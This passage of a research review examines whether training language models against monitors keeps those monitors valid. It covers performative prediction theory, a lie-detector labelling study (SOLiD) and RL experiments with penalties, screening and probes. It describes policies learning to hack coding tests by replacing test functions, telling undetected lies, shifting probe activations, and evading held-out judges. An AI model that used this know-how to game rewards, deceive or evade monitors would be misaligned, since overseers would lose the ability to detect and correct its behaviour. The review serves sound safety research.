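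However, an optimiser is not quite an opponent. An opponent would look for evasion because it hurts the developer. GRPO reinforces honest solutions and missed hacks equally, so which of them spreads depends on things like how often the policy produces each at the start, and how far the policy can move before KL regularisation outweighs the gain in reward. (A model that understood its training and planned around the monitor would be closer to an opponent.)

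The minimum is therefore best read as a lower bound. If training is better even at the minimum, the developer doesn't need to know anything more. Otherwise the choice depends on the true chance. If the held-out monitor has a 90% chance of being valid, training is better only if the monitor's chance of being valid under training is above about 69%.

### Goodhart's law and performativity

Goodhart's law dates from 1975, when the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once policymakers use it for control. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) gives the example of a model that predicts how well children will do at school partly from the number of books at home. A family that learns this can buy more books. The children may leave them unread, which makes the prediction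 wrong, or they may read them and do better at school. Training against a monitor can likewise make the monitor wrong or actually improve the model's behavior, and Goodhart's law gives no way of telling which to expect.

Kehrenberg and colleagues also point out that a measure can fail without anyone trying to manipulate it. If a navigation service recommends the fastest road after a concert and enough drivers take it, the road becomes congested. Researchers call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts, whether or not anyone is trying to manipulate it.

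*Performative Prediction*, a 2023 survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, traces this worry in economics to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast changes the economy and so invalidates itself. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, showed that a forecast can come true even if publishing it changes the outcome. Suppose the forecast and the outcome are both numbers between 0 and 1, and the outcome changes continuously with the published forecast. A forecast of 0 can't be too high, and a forecast of 1 can't be too low, so some forecast in that range must match the outcome that follows its publication.

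### Stable and optimal points

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in the paper *Performative Prediction*, brought this idea into machine learning. Let *θ* stand for a model's parameters. The distribution map *D*(*θ*) gives the distribution of cases that the model will meet after its deployment. Perdomo and colleagues describe it as the result of an intervention that sets the parameters to *θ*, so *D*(*θ*) is causal in the same sense as the probabilities in causal decision theory. The performative risk is the model's average loss on the cases that it brings about:

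PR(*θ*) = E<sub>*z* ~ *D*(*θ*)</sub>[ℓ(*z*; *θ*)].

The parameters appear in both the loss and the distribution. An optimal point is a *θ* that minimises the whole expression. A stable point is a *θ* that minimises the loss on *D*(*θ*) with the distribution held fixed, so a developer who collects new data and retrains gets the same model.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Suppose, with invented values in their formulas, that a model forecasts heads with probability 0.5 + *θ*, while the true probability is 0.7 + 0.2*θ*. At *θ* = 0 the coin lands heads 70% of the time, so the first retraining sets *θ* to 0.2. That raises the true probability to 74%, so the next retraining sets *θ* to 0.24, then 0.248, approaching 0.25. At that value the forecast and the true probability are both 75%, so retraining no longer changes *θ*.

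This point is stable but not optimal. At *θ* = 1/3 the model forecasts 83% for a coin that lands heads 77% of the time, yet its average squared error is lower than at the stable point (0.183 against 0.188). A more lopsided coin is easier to predict, and that gain outweighs the error from the inaccurate forecast. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways of reducing the loss. Learning fits the model to the current data, and steering moves the data to where prediction is easier.

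Stability is much easier to check than optimality because it takes only data from the current deployment, whereas optimality depends on how the world would respond to every other model. But Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because a stable model always looks best on the data it brings about, even when deploying a different model would work better.

### When repeated retraining converges

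Repeated retraining doesn't always converge. In one example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 0 if the model's forecast is at least one half and 1 if it is lower. Each retrained model forecasts the last outcome, which produces the opposite outcome, so the forecasts alternate between 0 and 1 forever. The 1954 continuity argument doesn't apply because the outcome jumps when the forecast crosses one half.

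Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a unique stable point under three assumptions and one inequality:

- The loss is *γ*-strongly convex in the parameters, which means that it curves upwards in every direction at a rate of at least *γ*.
- The loss is *β*-smooth, so that its gradient changes by at most *β* times the change in the parameters or in the data.
- The distribution map is *ε*-sensitive, so that changing the parameters by some distance moves the distribution by at most *ε* times that distance. The measure here is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance over which one has to shift probability to turn one distribution into the other.
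- The sensitivity is low enough that *ε* < *γ*/*β*.

If two models differ by a distance *d*, their data differ by at most *εd*, so the gradients of the loss differ by at most *βεd*. Because the loss has a curvature of at least *γ*, the best models for the two sets of data then differ by at most *βεd*/*γ*. Each retraining therefore multiplies the distance to the stable point by *εβ*/*γ* or less. When the inequality holds, this factor is below 1 and the distance shrinks toward zero. At 0.5, ten rounds reduce it by a factor of about 1,000. If the loss also changes by at most *L* times any change in the data, all stable and optimal points are within 2*Lε*/*γ* of each other, so a stable point is a reasonable substitute for an optimal one when the performative effect is weak.

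Retraining can fail if any one of the assumptions doesn't hold. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a loss *βyθ*, with *θ* between −1 and 1 and an outcome *y* = *εθ*. The loss is linear in *θ*, so it has no curvature. At *θ* = 1 the outcome is positive, which makes −1 the best next choice, where the outcome is negative and the best next choice is 1. Retraining therefore alternates between the two forever, however small *ε* is.

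### Retraining a monitor

Many developers would respond to a failing monitor by retraining it. To apply the theory, let *θ* be the monitor's parameters and *D*(*θ*) the responses the policy writes after training against that monitor, with correct labels from hidden tests or human review. In each round, the developer trains the policy, labels a fresh sample of its responses, and fits a new monitor to that labeled sample.

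The closest case that Perdomo and colleagues study is strategic classification, in which loan applicants change their details to get a better score from a bank. Each applicant maximises the benefit of the new details minus the cost of changing them. A policy in training similarly maximises its reward minus a KL term. In the standard version, the applicants' changes don't affect whether they will repay the loan, whereas a policy can also respond to the monitor's penalty by solving the task, so that its response is no longer a hack. A model that assumes the policy can only game the monitor would therefore overstate how badly the monitor does.

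If the monitor is a neural network, the theorem's first assumption fails, because a network's loss is not convex in its weights, let alone strongly convex. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) instead uses the fact that common losses are convex in the network's predictions. It assumes that the distribution depends only on those predictions, and proves that retraining then converges, or at least comes close to a stable classifier if the set of available networks isn't convex.

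In exchange, they need a stricter limit on how far the data can move, measured by the χ² divergence, which divides the squared change in each probability by the old probability. This limit is hard for a policy under reinforcement learning to meet. If one kind of response goes from one in a million to one in ten, it alone contributes about 10,000 to the divergence. A small change in the monitor would break the limit if it made just one rare kind of hack rewarding.

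Using a linear probe as the monitor removes the first problem, because a logistic regression with a quadratic penalty on its weights has a strongly convex loss. The second problem remains, because the policy is still a neural network and nobody has a general bound on how strongly it reacts to a small change in the probe. Suppose a probe can recognise either of two kinds of hack but not both, and the policy moves to whichever kind the probe misses. Retraining then switches the probe back and forth between the two, like the forecasts that alternate between 0 and 1. The theory can't rule this out without an estimate of *ε*, so experiments are needed to find out whether a retrained probe keeps detecting the policy's hacks.

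The original theory also assumes that *D*(*θ*) depends only on the current model and not on earlier ones. A developer can roughly satisfy this assumption by restarting the policy from the same checkpoint in every round. If the developer instead continues from the last policy, habits it learned against earlier monitors may persist. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe "stateful" versions of the theory for such cases. Their convergence results also require the distribution to be insensitive to its own past.

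The other assumption is that samples from *D*(*θ*) are easy to obtain. Kehrenberg and colleagues consider repeated retraining practical only if this holds, but here each sample requires a new training run and new labels. They also describe an alternative by Xue and Sun, who apply the max-min rule to the distribution map. Xue and Sun start from a best guess of the map and choose the model that does best under the worst map within a fixed distance of that guess.

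Even if retraining were guaranteed to converge, the resulting monitor might not be useful. For example, a monitor that flags every response lowers every reward by the same amount. GRPO subtracts the average reward, so the policy trains as if there were no monitor. If this policy ends up hacking on every prompt, every flag is correct, so the monitor has no errors and retraining on the new data gives no reason to change it. The monitor is then both stable and optimal in Perdomo and colleagues' sense, although the penalty has done nothing to reduce the hacking. Performative risk counts only the monitor's mistakes, so a developer who uses it to choose a monitor has to add a separate term for how much the policy hacks.

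## An experiment with a lie detector in the labelling step

Cundy and Gleave measured how training changes a monitor's validity when the monitor affects only the labels. They imagine a developer who trains a model on preferences from two kinds of human labeller. Cheap labellers prefer a convincing lie to the truth because they don't notice the lie, while expensive labellers notice it and prefer the truth. A lie detector scores every response, and those it flags go to the expensive labellers. Cundy and Gleave call this Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors, or SOLiD.

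A lie detector can help developers catch more lies with the same number of expensive labels. Suppose 10% of 120,000 responses are lies, and a detector trained on 300 known lies catches 80% of lies and wrongly flags 5% of truthful responses. Finding the 300 lies takes about 3,000 expensive labels, and reviewing the flagged responses takes another 15,000. If the developer used those 18,000 labels on random responses instead, they would catch only 15% of the lies.

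### How the labels reward lying

The experiment uses DolusChat, a dataset of about 65,000 conversations that Cundy and Gleave generated with commercial language models. Each conversation gives an assistant some background facts and a question, followed by one truthful and one deceptive answer. An answer counts as deceptive if the background facts directly contradict it. In one example, the assistant is an app whose log records that it recommended age-inappropriate content to children because of a faulty filter. The company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual happened recently. The truthful answer reports the incident, and the deceptive one denies it.

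Of the 65,000 conversations, 3,250 were for evaluation, 2,925 for training the probe, 325 for setting its threshold, and the remaining 58,500 for training the policy. The main policy was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model with eight billion parameters.

No people labelled the pairs. Cundy and Gleave simulated the labellers by giving a reward of 2 to a lie that the detector misses, 1 to a truthful answer and −1 to a lie that the detector flags. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, turns the rewards into the probability that the lie gets the better label:

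*P*(lie preferred) = exp(*R*<sub>lie</sub>) / [exp(*R*<sub>lie</sub>) + exp(*R*<sub>truth</sub>)].

An undetected lie therefore wins about 73% of the time. For a detected lie, Cundy and Gleave write 5%, but their formula gives e<sup>−1</sup>/(e<sup>−1</sup> + e), which is about 12%. Two later accounts agree with the formula. *Avoiding AI Deception*, a summary of the study by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, reports that the truth wins 88% of the time against a detected lie. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, gives about 12% for the lie. The 5% may come from comparing a detected lie with an undetected one, which gives 4.7%, but no pair in the dataset contains two lies. If the code used the formula, the mistake affects only the description.

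The incentive to lie is thus an assumption of the experiment. Its results can show when a detector overcomes that incentive, but not how often real labellers reward lies.

### Why a fixed detection rate misleads

If the detector's true positive rate is *t*, a lie earns on average

*t* · (−1) + (1 − *t*) · 2 = 2 − 3*t*.

A truthful answer earns 1, which is more than a lie earns on average once *t* is above one third. At *t* = 0.8, a lie earns −0.4 on average. The labels give a similar threshold. The average chance that a lie wins its pair is about 0.73 − 0.61*t*, which falls below one half once *t* is above 0.38. A model that couldn't tell detected lies from undetected ones should therefore learn to be truthful with almost any of the detectors in the study.

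That isn't what happened. Cundy and Gleave report these results for three trained policies, each tested on 100 prompts:

| Training method | True positive rate on the dataset | Average reward for a lie if that rate stayed fixed | Share of the policy's answers that were lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | −0.85 | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 0.29 | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | −0.46 | 15% |

In the middle row, a lie should have earned much less than the truth, yet the policy lied almost all the time. The detector caught 57% of the lies that other models wrote for the dataset, but this rate, *t*, can fall as the policy changes, as it can with a penalty. If the detector catches only 5% of the trained policy's lies, a lie earns 1.85. Cundy and Gleave found that their deceptive policies evaded the detector used in training with very high probability.

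An undetected lie earns a reward of 2 however good the detector is. As long as *t* is below 1, a policy that could identify which lies would go undetected would do best by telling them, and Cundy and Gleave concede that their method doesn't remove this incentive. Some of the policies became honest anyway, which needs explaining.

### Detector accuracy

In the GRPO runs, the labels affect the policy only through the reward model. The reward model has to learn from the labelled pairs that some lies are rated highly, and an accurate detector leaves few examples of this. With 58,500 pairs, a true positive rate of 60% leaves 23,400 undetected lies, and 95% leaves about 2,900.

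Lying fell sharply as the detector improved. According to *Avoiding AI Deception*, GRPO policies lied in more than 85% of their answers when the detector caught 60–70% of lies, and in less than 25% when it caught more than 80%. The exact detection rate at which policies switched from mostly lying to mostly honest answers is uncertain. Cundy and Gleave put it at about 70% in one passage, about 75% in another and around 60% in an appendix, so a range of 60–80% is safer. They advise developers to use only detectors that catch more than 90% of lies.

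Cundy and Gleave also tested whether a stronger reward model would make evasion easier. They trained the replacement directly on the true rewards, which depended on whether the detector had caught each lie. With it, the policy became honest only above a true positive rate of about 75%, compared with 60% for the ordinary reward model. This supports the idea that honesty depended partly on the reward model failing to recognise undetected lies, and it suggests that the thresholds won't carry over to a developer with a better reward model. But the researchers doubt that this failure explains all of the honesty. When the true positive rate fell from 88% to 70%, the stronger reward model's success at recognising undetected lies rose only from about 35% to 55%, while the policy's lying rose from about 25% to 90%.

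Even in the honest runs, the detector wasn't fully valid. *Avoiding AI Deception* reports that when policies did lie, the detector almost always missed it at the threshold used in training. A developer who saw few flags from the 95% run would be right that lying was rare, but couldn't rely on the detector to find the remaining lies. A lower threshold might help, since many lies in the 57% run still scored well above truthful answers. Cundy and Gleave could have caught more of those lies by accepting more false positives.

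False positives matter more in a cheaper variant, SOLiD-Defer, which gives every flagged answer a reward of −1 without asking an expensive labeller. At a true positive rate of 80%, this saves about 48,600 expensive labels. The policies behaved much as before up to a rate of 90%, but lying increased again above that. Cundy and Gleave suggest that the wrongly flagged truthful answers taught the reward model more about the detector. However, the increase may well have been noise, since one policy in their results lied unusually often, and Hollinsworth and colleagues found no such increase even when the detector wrongly flagged about half of all truthful answers.

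### Exploration

DPO policies were far more honest than GRPO policies trained on the same labelled pairs. The DPO policies lied in less than 25% of their answers at true positive rates that Cundy and Gleave consider realistic. Their lying rate rose gradually as the detector got worse, and *Avoiding AI Deception* reports that it never exceeded 65%.

Based on the corrected 12% figure, a policy that lied as often as the labels favour lies would lie in about 23% of its answers when the detector catches 82% of lies. The DPO policy in the table lied in 15%. DPO thus seems to learn roughly how often the labels favour lies, but not much about which lies escape the detector.

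Cundy and Gleave suggest that exploration explains the difference between GRPO and DPO. GRPO gets scores for eight of the policy's own answers to each prompt. DPO has only one fixed pair per question, which makes it hard to separate the features that fool the detector from everything else in the answers. This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate exploration, because DPO also differs from GRPO in not using a reward model. Runs that changed only how widely GRPO explores would be a cleaner test. One drawback of DPO is that it usually gives worse results than on-policy methods.

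### The strength of KL regularisation

With a detector that caught about 68% of lies, the rate of lying depended strongly on the KL coefficient *β*. At values below 0.05, about 90% of the GRPO policy's answers were undetected lies, and the text became repetitive. *Avoiding AI Deception* reports that the lie rate fell from a peak of 95% to about 25% as *β* rose from 0 to 0.5.

A calculation shows why. If training finds the best possible trade-off between reward and closeness to the reference model, it multiplies the reference model's probability of each answer by exp(*R*/*β*) and rescales. The reward for an undetected lie is 1 higher than for the truth, so the lie's odds relative to the truth grow by a factor of exp(1/*β*). Suppose the reference model writes 5 undetected lies for every 95 truthful answers. At *β* = 0.5, the factor is 7.4, and the lies' share of these answers rises from 5%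 to 28%. At *β* = 0.1, the default in the study, the factor is about 22,000, and nearly all of these answers are lies.

KL regularisation can't explain all of the results. At *β* = 0.1, the same calculation predicts constant lying for any detector that misses some lies, but the policy trained with the 95% detector lied only 8% of the time. Cundy and Gleave think the reward model failed to pick up on the few undetected lies in that case, so the policy had little to gain from them. Consistent with this, changing *β* had much less effect when the detector caught 91%. For DPO, changing *β* made no clear difference.

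KL regularisation helps only if the reference model is already honest. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared the influences on their final policies and found that, in most settings, the reference model's own rate of undetected lying mattered about as much as the reward model's preference for such lies. Cundy and Gleave question whether strong regularisation is practical for frontier models, because developers of reasoning models use smaller and smaller values of *β*.

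### Model size and the spread between runs

Cundy and Gleave repeated the GRPO experiment with models of one, three and eight billion parameters. They found no clear trend with model size because the results varied too much between runs, but models of all three sizes became mostly honest when the detector caught more than 90% of lies. They ran each setting with at least two random seeds, which is enough to distinguish 8% lying from 93% but not to locate a threshold precisely.

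Hollinsworth and colleagues extended the range of model sizes to 405 billion parameters, adjusting *β* during training so that every policy moved about the same distance from its reference model. With a detector that caught 99% of lies, undetected lies fell from 34% of answers for the smallest Llama model to 14% for the largest. The trend was reliable only when the detector caught at least 80% of lies, and the largest model was trained with only one random seed.

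Before any of this training, the smallest models gave deceptive answers about 80% of the time, often because they made things up, while the largest did so less than 20% of the time. At true positive rates of 80% or lower, the larger reward models had a stronger preference for undetected lies. The greater honesty of the larger reference models seems to have outweighed this, so it would be a mistake to conclude that larger models are worse at evasion.

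The follow-up also suggests that the original study undercounted lies. Both studies used GPT-4o to judge which answers were deceptive, but Hollinsworth and colleagues gave it stricter instructions that also cover answers that mislead without an outright contradiction. For the untrained eight-billion-parameter model, GPT-4o labelled 23.5% of answers as lies under the old instructions and 30% under the new ones. For a policy trained with a 70% detector, the figures were 57.5% and 74%. A human reviewer agreed with the stricter version in 28 of the 33 disagreements about the trained policy. The gap was larger after training, so the less strict judge had become less accurate on the most important answers, those from the trained policy.

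### The kinds of lies and the detector's view of them

Cundy and Gleave scored a trained policy's answers by passing the text through the original model and applying the probe to that model's activations, so the policy could evade the detector only by changing what it wrote. The experiment therefore can't show whether training would also change the policy's own activations in a way that defeats a probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues checked part of this by training a new probe on freshly labelled activations from the policy, and their estimates of undetected lying hardly changed. But because the new probe was fitted to those activations, the check doesn't measure how well the old probe would have worked on them.

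The lies are also simple enough that anyone who reads the background facts can spot them. In their summary, Hollinsworth and colleagues call the setting "somewhat contrived" and accept that a monitor that reads the text would outperform the detector. The detector was also trained on the same kind of conversation that it later scored. At a true positive rate of 90%, such a detector wrongly flagged 0.3% of truthful answers for a Llama model and 1.9% for a Qwen model. Detectors trained on other datasets wrongly flagged 4–14% for Llama and 43–67% for Qwen, which would make reviewing every flag very expensive.

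Hollinsworth and colleagues also collected lies that models told without being instructed to deceive, 271 from the eight-billion-parameter Llama model and 122 from the 70-billion one. The detector, which was nearly perfect on lies told on request, flagged only 9% and 2% of these, respectively. Many were subtle, and some disclosed the damaging fact almost as plainly as the truthful answer did, so it isn't clear that a good detector should have caught them all. But at a 9% detection rate, 2 − 3*t* is 1.73, so the labels would reward such lies even before the policy had learned to evade the detector.

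## Experiments with penalties and screening during reinforcement learning

Cundy and Gleave's lie detector affected training only through the labels, and it always read the original model's activations. Wong and colleagues used penalties and screening, with probes that read the activations of the model being trained. They also ran a comparison that the lie-detector study lacks, using simulated monitors whose accuracy training cannot reduce.

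### Three environments with known loopholes

Wong and colleagues used Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, as the policy in every experiment, and it answered without a chain of thought. They repeated each setting with ten random seeds, which mainly change the order of the training data. The KL coefficient was 0.001, a hundredth of Cundy and Gleave's default, so regularisation presumably did little to constrain the policy.

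Most of the results come from a coding environment with 992 medium and hard programming problems. A program earns a reward of 0.5 if it compiles and another 3.0 if it passes all the tests. A program can exploit a loophole by replacing the function that runs the tests. A response counts as a hack if it passes with its own version of that function but fails the real tests. In the researchers' pilot study, *Steering RL Training* (2025), the untrained model used the loophole, or tried to, in only 0.09% of its responses. In the main study, the model learned to hack in every unmonitored run on these problems.

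The other two environments have less clear-cut loopholes. In medical chat, the model answers patients whose questions suggest a diagnosis, which is wrong half the time. Agreeing with a physician's reference answer earns 1.0, and agreeing with a patient's wrong suggestion still earns 0.5. In the third, the model writes short biographies and earns points for correctness, detail and quality, with detail counting double. Without a monitor, it learned to pack the biographies with invented facts, and the average share of its claims that Wikipedia supported fell from 23% to 11%.

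Because the researchers know each loophole, they can label hacks without relying on the monitor they are testing. But the results cover only one small model and three loopholes that the researchers set up themselves. A company training a much larger model has to look for hacks that nobody has described in advance.

### Monitors with random errors

Wong and colleagues first tried two ordinary monitors on the coding problems: a judge (the much larger model Qwen3-235B) and a probe they had trained on general examples of deception, without any coding hacks. Each flag reduced the policy's reward by 3.0. In most runs, the policy still learned to hack. Policies trained against the judge solved slightly more problems than the untrained model, and those trained against the probe solved slightly fewer.

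The researchers then simulated monitors by randomly flipping some of the responses' true labels. Flipping 10% of the labels gives a monitor that is 90% accurate. They also simulated monitors that were 70% accurate and 50% accurate, where 50% is no better than a coin toss.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automated graders, explains why it matters that the errors are random. An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the response is actually good or bad, and systematic if it also depends on another property of the response, such as its format. A policy can learn to produce a property that triggers a systematic error, but it can't learn to trigger a random one, because every kind of hack is equally likely to get through.

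A monitor with random errors therefore satisfies Savage's assumption by design. The 70% monitor catches 70% of hacks throughout training, whatever the policy does. If real monitors also kept their accuracy, they should work about as well as simulated ones with the same error rates.

Wong and colleagues found that the simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy suppressed hacking at least as well as real monitors that had been equally accurate or better before training. The policy could also solve at least as many problems afterwards. The judge had been right on 86% of stored coding responses and the probe on 76%, so the 70% monitor was less accurate than either.

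The researchers explain the success of the 90% monitor by comparing average rewards. A hack earns 0.5 + 3.0 but loses 3.0 nine times out of ten, for an average of 3.5 − 0.9 × 3.0 = 0.8. By the time hacking starts to spread, the model solves about 35% of the problems it attempts honestly. If the monitor falsely flags one honest attempt in ten, an honest attempt earns an average of 0.5 + 0.35 × 3.0 − 0.1 × 3.0 = 1.25, which is more than a hack earns.

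The same calculation works for the other monitors, using their error rates before training:

| Monitor | Hacks flagged | Honest responses flagged | Average reward for a hack | Average reward for an honest attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Random errors, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 1.40 | 0.65 |
| Judge | 67% | 3.5% | 1.48 | 1.45 |
| Probe | 51% | 9.6% | 1.97 | 1.26 |

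Given these numbers, the comparison with the 90% monitor is weaker than it looks. The real monitors caught far fewer hacks to begin with, and hacking earned at least as much reward as trying under both. They could therefore have failed even if their accuracy had not dropped during training.

The 70% monitor is a better test. It should deter hacking much less than the judge does, because hacking earns 0.75 more reward than trying under the 70% monitor and almost no more under the judge. Yet it did at least as well in training, as one would expect if the judge became less accurate once its verdicts affected the reward. The evidence would be stronger if honesty had earned more reward than hacking under the 70% monitor. Because it didn't, "at least as well" may mean only that both monitors failed in many runs. The cleanest comparison would be a simulated monitor with the judge's error rates,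 67% and 3.5%, but with the errors placed at random.

In work on noisy rewards, *Rate or Fate?* (2026) measures a grader's quality by Youden's index, *J*, which is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) describes a modelling result in which wrong answers die out during training if *J* is above zero and spread if it is below. This result applies to a grader that supplies the whole reward, whereas the monitors in the table have to cancel a reward that hacks already receive. When the penalty equals the reward for passing the tests, *J* has to be larger than the share of honest attempts that fail, which is 0.65 here. All four monitors have a positive *J*, but only the 90% monitor, at 0.80, exceeds 0.65. The judge has a *J* of 0.64, the probe 0.41 and the 70% monitor 0.40.

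Average rewards can also obscure the problems where hacking has the greatest advantage. A penalty of 3.0 only cancels the reward for passing, so a flagged hack earns 0.5, the same as an unflagged program that compiles but fails. If the model can't solve a problem, its honest attempts earn an average of 0.2 under the 90% monitor, while its hacks earn 0.8. This may be why the model learned to hack in one of the three pilot runs with a 90% monitor and a penalty. *Steering RL Training* concludes that the penalty must be large enough to make hacks earn less on average than failed attempts. At 90% accuracy, a penalty of 4.0 would achieve this, with hacks earning an average of −0.1 and failed attempts 0.1.

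In the pilot, the probe did better than the random-error monitor, the opposite of the later result. The probe was only 80% accurate during training, but none of the three runs that used it as a penalty learned to hack. With the 90% random-error monitor, the average rate of hacking was 15%. Most of that average came from a single run, so the comparison is weak evidence. The probe was also different, because the researchers had trained it on hacks from the same environment. A monitor with systematic errors does worse than one with random errors only if the policy finds the systematic errors.

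### Evasion or ordinary change

Even a held-out monitor can lose accuracy as training changes what the policy writes. Neither this nor evasion affects the simulated monitors, because they start from the true labels. The gap between real and simulated monitors could therefore come from evasion or from ordinary changes in the policy's writing, and only evasion would make validity depend on the developer's choice.

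The researchers' test of their monitors helps separate the two. The stored responses came partly from the untrained model and partly from three runs that had learned to hack without a monitor, so the judge's 86% accuracy already includes the ordinary effects of learning to hack in this environment. If the judge did much worse on hacks from monitored runs, something else was probably responsible. This isn't conclusive, because three runs can't cover every way a policy might change. Matched runs with and without the judge in the reward would settle the question more directly.

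For probes, Wong and colleagues use a more specific measurement they call representation drift. They pass the same response through the trained model and the original model and compare the probe's two scores. Because the text is identical, any difference must come from the model's internal activations. After training with the probe as a penalty, the trained model's scores were 0.24 lower on average, on a scale from 0 to 1 (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.37).

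Drift developed only after hacking had become common in these runs, so it can't have allowed the hacking to start. It was largest in the layer the probe read, which suggests the penalty caused it. But the researchers had picked that layer because the probe worked best there. If learning to hack changes how a model represents hacking, the change might be most visible in the same layer even without a penalty.

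Wong and colleagues also trained a probe on hacks from the environment itself, using the outputs of three unmonitored runs. Before training, this probe had an AUROC of 0.98. When the researchers repeated the same three runs with the probe as a penalty, none learned to hack and the probe's scores did not drift. The probe also suppressed hacking in seven runs with new seeds, but its scores drifted by 0.32, at least as much as the general deception probe's. The researchers interpret this difference to mean that a probe has to fit a particular run very closely to avoid drift. Few developers could afford that, since they would have to do every large training run twice, first without the probe and then with it.

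### How strong the penalty is

To study the trade-off between deterring hacking and encouraging evasion, Wong and colleagues define monitor reward dominance as the average penalty divided by the average reward before penalties, measured over the first 20 training steps. For example, if a monitor flags 10% of responses and each flag carries a penalty of 3.0, the average penalty is 0.3. A model that solves 20% of the problems has an average reward of 1.1 before penalties, so the dominance is about 0.27.

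Hacks are very rare in the first 20 steps, so nearly all of these early flags are false positives. A high dominance therefore means the monitor is penalising many honest responses.

The researchers varied dominance in three ways. They gave the penalty half, the same or double the weight of the reward for passing the tests. They changed the monitor's threshold. They also compared fixed penalties with screening and with progressive penalties, which grow with the monitor's score.

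Stronger signals suppressed hacking more, with a correlation of −0.65 between dominance and hacking. The weakest settings had no effect. With its strictest threshold, for instance, the probe flagged only 13% of hacks in tests before training, so a hack would still earn an average reward of 3.1. In such runs the policy did not have to evade the monitor, because it could hack and be penalized only occasionally.

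Stronger signals also went with more drift in the probe's scores, but the correlation was much weaker, at −0.24 (negative because scores fell further as dominance rose). Squaring the two correlations shows that dominance accounts for about 42% of the variation in hacking but only 6% of the variation in drift. Dominance is therefore a reasonable guide to whether a penalty will work, but not to how much it will damage the probe. The same analysis was not possible for judges because their dominance ranged only from 0 to 0.15.

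At the strongest setting, a progressive penalty with double weight, 40% of runs collapsed. The policy stopped solving problems and settled on useless answers that the monitor rarely flagged. Almost every response loses some reward under a progressive penalty, and at double weight the average loss was nearly as large as the reward for a correct program, so the policy had little to gain from correctness. Wong and colleagues classify these collapses as evasion and count them as failures, along with the runs that hacked. Collapses were rare overall, occurring in 12 of the study's 670 runs, including two that were unrelated to a monitor.

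In one run with a very sensitive probe, the policy never hacked, but training still damaged the monitor. The probe flagged about 60% of responses at the start, all of them wrongly, and almost none by the end. When the researchers tested the probe on stored hacks, its true positive rate had fallen from 89% to 48%. The penalties for false positives were enough to change what the probe read, even though the policy had no misbehaviour to hide and so wasn't evading the monitor in the usual sense. This is a single run, but it suggests that a developer can get the behaviour they wanted and lose much of the monitor's ability to detect hacks.

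### Screening

When Wong and colleagues used a probe for screening instead of penalties, its scores didn't drift. One likely reason is that screening removes a flagged response before GRPO compares the group, so no update pushes the policy away from that response the way a penalty would.

Hacking continued anyway, through hacks that the probe could not detect from the start. When the monitor was a judge, screening was no better than penalties.

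The researchers also tried screening with the true labels, which removed every hack from training. In four of the ten runs, the model still learned to hack. This happened because some responses replaced the test function but also solved the problem, so they did not count as hacks and kept their full reward. Training on them made replacing the test function more common, and full hacks followed. With screening, then, even a perfectly accurate monitor isn't enough if its target is too narrow. This qualifies the assumption behind the table at the start of this report, that training against a valid monitor reduces hacking.

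Penalizing the same hacks does discourage the habit, because it lowers the reward for some of the responses that replace the test function. In the pilot, a penalty based on the true labels kept hacking at about 0%, while it rose to 0.9% with screening. Across all the pilot's monitors, hacking exceeded 20% in four screening runs and one penalty run.

The pilot also showed that when a monitor flags most of a batch, screening leaves few responses to learn from, so a handful of missed hacks can dominate the update. However, policies trained with screening solved about 2.3% more problems than those trained with penalties from equally accurate monitors. When a monitor wrongly flags an honest response, screening only discards it, whereas a penalty discourages it.

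### Judges that had no part in training

A developer could train against one judge and keep a second out of training to check the results. Wong and colleagues tested this by giving three other judges the responses from three of the runs trained against Qwen3-235B.

| Judge | Role | Fall in accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | In the reward | 43% | |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Held out | 34% | 19–50% |
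| Kimi K2.5 | Held out | 33% | 14–51% |
| GLM 5.1 | Held out | 30% | 12–48% |

The held-out judges' performance fell by most of the amount that the trained-against judge's did, although the held-out judges' scores never affected the reward. The four judges seem to share weaknesses, so a policy that learns to exploit one judge's errors also gets past the others. How a developer uses one monitor can therefore affect how well a held-out monitor works.

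Some of the fall in accuracy may instead come from a change in the mix of responses. If accuracy here covers all responses, it will drop as hacks replace honest programs, because judges are better at clearing honest programs than at catching hacks. In the tests before training, GLM 5.1 cleared 96% of honest responses and caught 67% of hacks. A shift from nearly all honest responses to nearly all hacks would lower its accuracy by up to 29 points, even if it judged each kind as well as before. That could account for almost all of its loss, but only a small part of the loss for Kimi K2.5, which cleared 95% of honest responses and caught 87% of hacks, or for DeepSeek V4 Flash, with 89% and 84%. The results also come from only three runs, and the intervals are wide.

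Wong and colleagues caution that transfer may be an artefact of weak judges or poor prompts, and they have some evidence that the choice of judge matters. Policies trained against GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of the test problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained against Qwen3-235B. Before training, the two judges were almost equally accurate, at 85% and 86%, so a developer choosing by test accuracy would have had no reason to prefer GLM 5.1 and might have picked Qwen3-235B. Letting the judge reason before scoring improved Qwen3-235B's accuracy at the end of training but reduced GLM 5.1's.

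### Easier problems

Hacking also depends on how often the model can solve problems without it. Wong and colleagues built three training sets of equal size, on which the untrained model solved 20%, 38% and 49% of the problems. Without any monitor, the model learned to hack in all the runs on the hardest set, compared with 60% of those on the easiest. Hacking also started about 70 steps later on the easiest set. The easier problems did more than delay hacking, because extending the runs from 400 to 800 steps barely changed how often it occurred.

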